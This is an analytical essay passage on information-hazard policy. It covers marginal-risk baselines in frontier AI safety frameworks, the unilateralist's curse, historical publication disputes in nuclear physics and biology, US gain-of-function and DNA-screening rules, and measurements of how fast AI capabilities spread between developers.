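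The low estimate for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. These assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they are harder to take for granted after Mythos Preview and AISI's low figure for the cost of a simulated attack with a downloadable model. The six steps still apply, but they need repeating as models and defences change.

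The result also depends on the baseline the assessor compares the release with. An open-weight model may add a lot compared with a web search but almost nothing compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Kapoor and colleagues recommend testing those safeguards before assuming that a closed release would be safer.

They acknowledge that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks, and it covers only threats already identified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections. It proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation.

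### When the baseline moves

Suppose ten releases each raise the risk by 10 percent over the previous release. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its original level. If each developer had instead compared the risk with that original level, the tenth would have reported an increase of about 159 percent.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. It warns that shifting to post-AI baselines could make each new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*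 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) repeats the warning and lists tracking accumulated risk as an unsolved problem.

A developer can also stay under a limit on added risk by dividing a large increase among several releases. If a company refuses any release that adds more than 5 percent to the risk, it can't release a model that adds 10 percent, but it can release two successive models that each add 4.9 percent, for a total of about 10 percent. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint and adds that the total also depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the risk rises by about 10 percent. The post compares a company that justifies its releases by their marginal risk to a laboratory that excuses its poor handling of dangerous viruses by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

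These worries matter in practice because several companies have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

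Some of the references were vague. Amazon planned to consider what a model adds to "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other models. Meta reserved its most serious category for cases where a threat would not occur without that particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly allowed themselves to weaken their protections if a competitor had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that the added risk would then be small, and promised to press for regulation in the United States. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, to make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the competitor.

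OpenAI's last condition would prevent an endless race to the bottom, since no company could lower its standards below those of the competitor it was copying. It would still let every company lower its standards to just above those of the least careful one.

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure but doubt that companies can assess it reliably. A company would have to know what its competitor's model can do, which can be hard to establish even for its own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether it had crossed a danger threshold. A company would also need to know about its competitor's protections, which may be secret. If it overestimates the competitor's model or underestimates those protections, it will weaken its own protections without good reason.

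The total risk may rise even if the company gets both judgements right. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second careless company harms more people. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone. And if one company drops its protections, that might give all the others permission to drop theirs at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

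The best defence of a moving baseline is that it measures what a decision can change. If nine models have already raised the risk, withholding the tenth will not undo that increase. A reader of the LessWrong post gave a more extreme example, in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The original poster agreed that the initial analysis had been too simple, because a second catastrophe would add nothing to the first.

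But any of the three developers could make the same calculation about itself. Each would find that it was responsible for less than three points, so the three results would add up to less than nine, although the total is 89.3. Each calculation is correct, but none of them can be used to decide what all three developers should do. This is also the best argument for Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its own release adds, while a government, or a group of developers trying to agree on a limit, needs to know the total.

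Other industries judge risk both against existing systems and against absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be at least as safe, overall, as existing ones. That baseline moves too, but if each new system is at least as safe as the last, it can only get stricter. British nuclear regulation also sets an absolute limit, treating a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends that each AI provider define the maximum risk it will accept in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

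Nobody can yet calculate such a figure well. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so comparing models is usually easier than estimating total risk. A developer could at least report how its model compares with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competing model.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the laboratories have mostly agreed about whether a result is dangerous. If they disagree, the one most optimistic about a result can release it to everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the details could help people develop defences or build a weapon. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details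 are widely known.

This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the world and makes honest, unbiased estimates, because those estimates are sometimes wrong.

In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the person acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose releasing a result has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Suppose also that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single holder will release the result if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16 percent. If N holders judge independently, the chance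 that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 58 percent with five holders and 82 percent with ten.

The formula is the same as for the chance of disaster among identical holders, but here all the holders mean well and p is each holder's chance of an honest mistake. Adding holders makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate more extreme, and release depends on the highest estimate. The opposite mistake, withholding a result that should be released, is rare. If the true value is +1, five holders will almost certainly release the result, because it stays secret only if all five are too pessimistic.

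The curse also helps make the claim that "someone else will release it anyway" true. In the case with ten holders, when one decides against release, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will release the result. That prediction is reasonable only because each of the others is deciding alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can each act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates. They suggest three ways to do this.

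The most obvious remedy is for the holders of the knowledge to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This may be impossible if they do not know about each other, and they may still disagree after talking. When the decision is whether to release dangerous information, sharing it for discussion may also be dangerous.

Each holder can also allow for the curse privately, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, by asking what the release is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the values of actions follow a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad actions are equally common. With two holders, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. With the threshold at 1, four holders would release a result worth −1 about 9 percent of the time,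 compared with 50 percent if they ignored the curse. They would still release a result worth +1 about 94 percent of the time. But few people could do this calculation in practice, because they would need to know how many other holders there are and how large everyone's errors tend to be.

The remaining way is for everyone to keep their own opinion but follow the group's decision, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest holder decide, because the group then makes no more mistakes than one person would. The following table applies the model to five holders with independent errors.

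| How the five holders decide | Chance of releasing a result worth −1 | Chance of releasing a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release it | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

A majority vote prevents most harmful releases and very few useful ones. If the holders cannot vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should imagine a vote and follow the likely result. The holders can also defer to existing laws or institutions. In 2003, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. But national laws can recreate the curse among countries, since the most permissive country may then decide for the rest.

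It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the people able to release a result leaves out everyone the release might harm. But outsiders cannot judge the result without knowing what it is, and telling them would release it.

The table also depends on the errors being independent. If all five holders rely on the same mistaken study, they make the same error, and the chance of a harmful release is 16 percent under every rule. This removes both the curse and the advantage of voting. AI laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers, so their errors are probably partly correlated.

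### Whether acting alone usually does harm

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that society already manages many such situations. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer model flags possible side effects, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Similarly, an entrepreneur who pursues an idea most people consider worthless will probably fail, but a market economy benefits when many people try.

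Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protections are missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He considers future AI an example of all three. He also thinks a large technology company should take more care than a small one, because it can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo its actions. His malaria example works because somebody can still stop the drug. Nobody can stop the use of model weights once the public has downloaded them, so his defence of acting alone does not extend easily to open-weight releases.

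Bostrom and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own principle. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that following it throughout history would have done more good than harm, because much of what people now recognise as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries opposed them. The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun, an implication they call embarrassing.

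Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the lone dissenters who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may have punished dissent so heavily that the curse brought it back towards the right level. Humanity may also have been lucky, which is less improbable than it sounds if all those separate decisions amounted to a single large bet on science that paid off.

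Bostrom and colleagues' second reply implies that removing the curse alone could make things worse if strong pressure to conform still exists. They think this pressure has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and for being first, so the curse may be a greater danger there than it was in Galileo's time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the pressure to conform remains strong. People still follow the crowd and protect their friends, institutions still withhold money and promotion from dissenters, and new ideas are hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It accepts that weapons technology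 needs particular caution, but argues that people already understand those dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. On this view, anyone who opposes a release should explain the specific harm they fear.

Readers of the post raised a good objection to some of the historical examples. In the model, everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to reach it. But Galileo and the Church had different values, as did Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US government documents about the Vietnam War, and many of the officials who kept them secret. The difference is even clearer between Tubman and the slaveholders. A vote among the people with power would have protected the wrongdoers. This is a serious problem for the principle of conformity, but it is little evidence of how often well-meaning colleagues make honest mistakes.

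Another reader thought acting alone might be good "until it suddenly isn't", because some modern technologies could do irreversible harm. Others replied that every age has believed something similar about its own inventions. The historical record cannot settle this. It contains no case of a single release ending civilisation, but if one had, nobody would be writing about it.

The post's requirement to name a specific harm is fair for most AI research, since most of it is harmless. Specific harms are harder to name when the danger depends on improvements that nobody has made yet, as it did with GPT-2. In those cases, someone who is unsure whether to release information can usually ask a few well-informed colleagues first. In the model, deciding by a majority of five people instead of one person's judgement reduces the chance of a harmful release from 16 percent to 3 percent and makes a useful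 release more likely.

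## Case histories from nuclear physics and biology

In 1939 a few physicists tried to get every laboratory studying uranium to agree not to publish their results. The attempt failed that spring, but a similar one largely succeeded in 1940. Biologists have since argued over at least four results that raised the same problem. In each case, only a small fraction of the people who could read about the result could use it.

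### Uranium fission, 1939 and 1940

By January 1939 physicists knew that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it (fission). They did not know whether fission released more neutrons. Enough of them could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction for more than five years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

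In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Only two groups were looking for the extra neutrons, one around Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but both believed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restriction. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

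The Columbia group had found the same thing and had just sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to withhold them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, he concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per split, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

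On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the leading Danish physicist, agreed to try it, although he doubted anyone could keep important results from military experts.

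Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Even if everyone did, they thought, copies of the unpublished papers might reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had observed the crucial neutrons. Szilard explained the mistake, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

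On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and three German physicists wrote to theirs. According to Weart, the French results prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

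Fermi and Joliot had both expected others to publish, but the field was much less crowded than they thought. The French paper then gave Columbia a reason to abandon secrecy, and the mistaken news report gave the French a reason to keep publishing. The number of readers mattered little. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a hugely destructive bomb as common knowledge in 1939, but the French estimate had more effect than the newspaper stories because it reached the few people who could judge it and get a government's attention.

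After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. The US government's uranium committee left any censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded colleagues to hold back their work too. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names.

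One of the withheld results was Fermi and a student's measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Fermi called secrecy absurd, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, asked him to keep the value to himself. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to a rare alternative that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American value might have changed the course of the war. This is a guess, because the Germans could have corrected their own mistake, and a reactor would still have left them far from a bomb.

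Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, also delayed a paper at Szilard's request. He had predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He did not realise that it offered the easiest route to a bomb. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission.

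Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the others among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government order.

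Breit's plan resembled the one Joliot had rejected, but by then Germany was defeating France and the French had already stopped publishing. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one journal, so a small committee could stop them.

Bostrom warns that concealing a secret can also reveal its value. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the physicists who had written them were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. It is unclear how much the letter influenced Stalin, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

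### Mousepox, bird flu, botulinum toxin and horsepox

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary version. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same kind of change might help smallpox evade its vaccine.

As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Australian government considered publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics replied that information about altering smallpox could only endanger society. Other researchers at the same institution thought that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, publication gave expert attackers little new information, though it could still have helped less skilled ones.

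Some experts thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues would still require a strong justification for publishing such a result, because the worst case is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilisation.

Ten years later, two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases, of which 454, or about 53 percent, were fatal. Such counts tend to miss mild infections, but even a much lower death rate would be alarming in a virus that spread easily between people. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method.

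A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers in full. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict Fouchier's paper. Officials discussed giving the details only to vetted laboratories, but no system existed for doing so. The board later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

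Supporters of publication wanted laboratories that monitor bird flu to know which mutations to look for. Opponents worried that publication could make it much easier for a malicious laboratory to make a dangerous strain. A warning that H5N1 could become contagious was enough to justify more monitoring, but laboratories could not look for the mutations without the list, which would also help an attacker.

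In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. At their request, the journal let them leave out the genetic sequence because no treatment existed. But without the sequence, fewer groups could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that it resisted existing antitoxins.

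So the secrecy had protected people from a smaller danger than the authors believed, while making the mistake harder to discover. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even state weapons programmes had struggled to spread toxins over large areas. They thought the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks. Giving the sequence to a few more laboratories from the start would probably have allowed the mistake to be corrected sooner without making the sequence public.

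In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. The researchers had ordered the DNA from a company and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which is officially kept in only two laboratories. Defenders answered that in 2002 other scientists had built poliovirus from its published sequence, so experts already expected larger viruses to be built.

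That argument, too, applies only to experts. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis asked whether the synthesis was an example of the unilateralist's curse. The synthesis showed that locking up samples of a virus gives less protection once people can order its DNA.

### Rules for dangerous research in the United States

American policy has long favoured openness. In 1985 the government declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Officials can still classify dangerous research or control its export, but critics consider both methods unsuitable for biology.

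The mousepox paper and the anthrax letters of 2001 increased pressure for a different approach. In 2004 an expert committee published the Fink Report, which identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review. The US government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the H5N1 papers but could only give advice.

By the time the board saw those papers, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to the dangerous result and show attackers which approaches worry experts most. They note that American fear of bioterrorism led al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Researchers also lose more by withholding results at this stage, because they have already done the work and universities seldom promote people for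 unpublished research.

Policies introduced in 2012 and 2014 moved review to an earlier stage. They covered a project only if it was one of the seven kinds of experiment and used an organism or toxin on a government list. Researchers could easily check whether the rules applied to their work, but neither mousepox nor horsepox was on the list, so either experiment could have gone ahead without review.

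Lists also miss dangers that arise when somebody combines individually harmless results. The Berkeley physicists saw nothing dangerous in their 1940 paper because they did not connect it with fission. Checking for such connections soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 papers can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Reviewers therefore have to rely on people who happen to know about related work, and secrecy makes such people harder to find.

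Further rules in 2017 required special review of research that might create pandemic viruses. The review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them to go ahead unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). A 2024 policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and research institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

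On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The term covers work that makes a disease-causing agent more dangerous. In June NIH suspended funding for existing projects of this kind, and ended it for those in countries of concern or without adequate oversight.

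The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could also seriously harm society. That harm can include an information hazard. Because the ban depends on what research might produce, it can cover work on a harmless organism that is on no list.

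Researchers must assess their own projects before applying for funding. If a project might have a banned outcome, an independent board has to review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers whose work unexpectedly appears to fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

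The policy is much weaker on publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for potentially dangerous papers, but does not require it. It does not ban purely computational work, such as developing software that designs biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Otherwise, the ban applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory, and by then the design may already have spread. The White House will set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

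Moving from lists to judgements about risk makes the rules less predictable. According to a report summarised in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of stricter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define objective criteria, but more precise criteria could recreate some of the gaps in the old lists. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the broader approach because no list can cover everything biologists might create.

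Scientists also disagree about whether the banned research is useful. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential for detecting, preventing and treating potential pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine. If he is right that there are none, a ban would sacrifice few benefits. But some of the benefits claimed for the H5N1 work concerned monitoring, which his challenge doesn't cover.

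In mid-November 2026 researchers were still waiting for NIH's instructions on how to apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, shows that research NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused. The policy has replaced its predecessors, but much of the new review system depends on those instructions. The policy also cannot stop research that receives no federal money. The government says stopping that research would require new legislation.

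Other rules try to keep people from getting the materials needed to use dangerous information. DNA suppliers can screen orders for sequences that might help someone make a pathogen. Such screening could have flagged an order like the one for horsepox. From 13 July 2027, scientists with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. Until then, earlier screening requirements apply to them.

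Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that suppliers will also have to screen for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resemble entries on a government list. He wrote before NIH issued its instructions in November, and complained that guidance for suppliers was late. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to extend the rules beyond federally funded science. Screening is useful only while attackers depend on suppliers that screen.

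### Why instructions are not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* examines past biological weapons programmes and finds that written instructions were not enough to reproduce a weapon. In the Soviet programme, moving production to a new site took years, even though the new team had documents and experienced colleagues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon.

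Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion about peaceful research in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* The team that synthesised poliovirus in 2002 relied on laboratory skills its members had learned through practice, which readers could not acquire from the team's paper alone. Both authors therefore argue that published instructions spread faster than the ability to use them.

This may be less true in future. Companies now sell equipment and services that replace some of the skills laboratories once had to teach, so an old paper can become useful to more people without any new publication. Past failures also had other causes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy and poor management kept scientists in weapons programmes from learning from one another, so an open group with the same skills might have done better. Novices who use AI for help face another obstacle besides a lack of practical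 skill. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* cites an analysis in which language models frequently gave them incorrect advice.

The evidence from biological weapons is also a poor guide to software, since ready-made attack code takes little skill to run. The delay between reading about an AI capability and using it may therefore be much shorter for capabilities that act through computers than for those that require laboratory work.

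### The limits of historical cases

Historians can trace the letters that followed the French paper, but they cannot know which letters physicists would have written if Joliot had agreed in 1939 to delay publishing it. German physicists already knew about fission and might have measured the neutrons themselves a few months later. That delay could have been important in a war, or it could have made no difference.

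The biological cases also provide little evidence that publication was safe. No known attack has been based on the mousepox, H5N1 or horsepox papers. But if each publication had an independent one-in-five chance of leading to an attack by now, there would still be a 51 percent chance of no attacks. An attacker might also need many more years to use the information.

Famous cases tend to be unusual. Weart calls fission a unique case of scientific self-censorship, possible because an exceptionally dangerous discovery coincided with the start of an exceptionally large war. Laboratories competing in peacetime may find it much harder to cooperate. The disputes in biology became well known because scientists disagreed in public, so these disputes provide little evidence about cases where a researcher quietly asked colleagues for advice and left out a detail.

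Successful secrecy is hard to study. Historians know about the fission papers because the war ended and physicists kept their letters. After the mousepox paper came out, stories circulated about other researchers who had found a surprising and potentially dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks, and never published. If the stories are true, nobody can tell how many attacks those decisions prevented or how many treatments they delayed.

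## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Researchers can date the spread of AI capabilities more precisely than the spread of nuclear or biological knowledge, because companies announce their models publicly and outsiders can run the same tests on each one. The dates show how long other developers took to match a result, but it is often less clear how they matched it. A developer needs to know both when deciding what to withhold.

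A capability can spread beyond its first developer in several ways. The developer may publish the method or release the weights. Another laboratory may reproduce the result, perhaps after hiring people who worked on the original. Somebody may leak or steal the weights. A competitor may also train its own model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only access to the service.

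### The spread of GPT-3-like models, 2020 to 2022

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies written by Ben Cottier in 2022, examines nine models, including GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020 and offered as a service. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later, but did not publish it for another year. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It scored about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks Cottier could compare.

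Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle for imitators of GPT-3 was the price of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who could train models that large. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a drop partly due to better processors. Even so, he was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly produced a comparable model on its own.

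He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped imitators, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors, but in his account they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Once they knew about GPT-3, they built their own. The managers in the invented flaw-finding example changed their minds in the same way.

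Published details mattered more to smaller groups. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published training settings. The lack of suitable public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. These estimates fit Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that very capable people benefit most from insights, while less capable people benefit most from code. They also suggest that a developer who advertises a result but withholds the method may still give its strongest rivals the only information they lacked.

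Cottier found that imitators of a closed model also benefited from what others released in the meantime, such as data sets, smaller models and software tools. He called this a "diffusion cascade". It resembles the project with six missing pieces, except that many organisations publish the pieces and none controls how many are published in total.

These estimates come from one researcher, Cottier, and many span about a factor of ten. He consulted around 30 experts, but his cases all concern one kind of model, and he mostly did not account for anything after August 2022. The effect of publicity is especially uncertain because it depends on what would have happened without it. Cottier guessed that if the papers on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size had not appeared, another developer would have made one of those discoveries about six months later. His plausible range was 1 to 18 months,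 and at the low end publication would have helped rivals very little.

Hiring leaves less of a public record than publication does. Cottier estimated that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of combined experience in training very large language models. A company could get that experience by hiring one or two people, who would bring their tacit knowledge regardless of what their former employer had published.

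Cottier left out leaks and theft, which did not seem to have contributed to the spread of capabilities by 2022. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and people could then get the models without Meta's approval. Large groups of approved holders are hard to keep secure because any one member can leak the weights.

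### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3, so the response to o1 is a better test of the effect of a demonstration alone. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of the model, which worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the full method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users.

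In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 arrived four months after the o1 preview, whereas an open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

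DeepSeek's researchers explained in a paper that they had rewarded the model for correct final answers to problems that a program could check, such as those in math. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length from this kind of training alone. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on thousands of examples of long reasoning, which human annotators had partly refined.

The claim that o1 prompted this work is only an inference. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the o1 preview, so it was already working in a similar direction. The preview may have persuaded DeepSeek's managers to commit more people and processors, or it may have changed little. R1 came out four months after the preview, so the preview saved DeepSeek eight months if it would otherwise have needed twelve, but only one month if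 it would have needed five.

DeepSeek could also have learned from the service. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in the *Nature* version of their paper that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in their training data contained some text that OpenAI's models had written. The case is good evidence that withholding a method may protect it for only a few months, but weaker evidence that the announcement alone was responsible for the method's spread.

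### The current lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

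The rule favors open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

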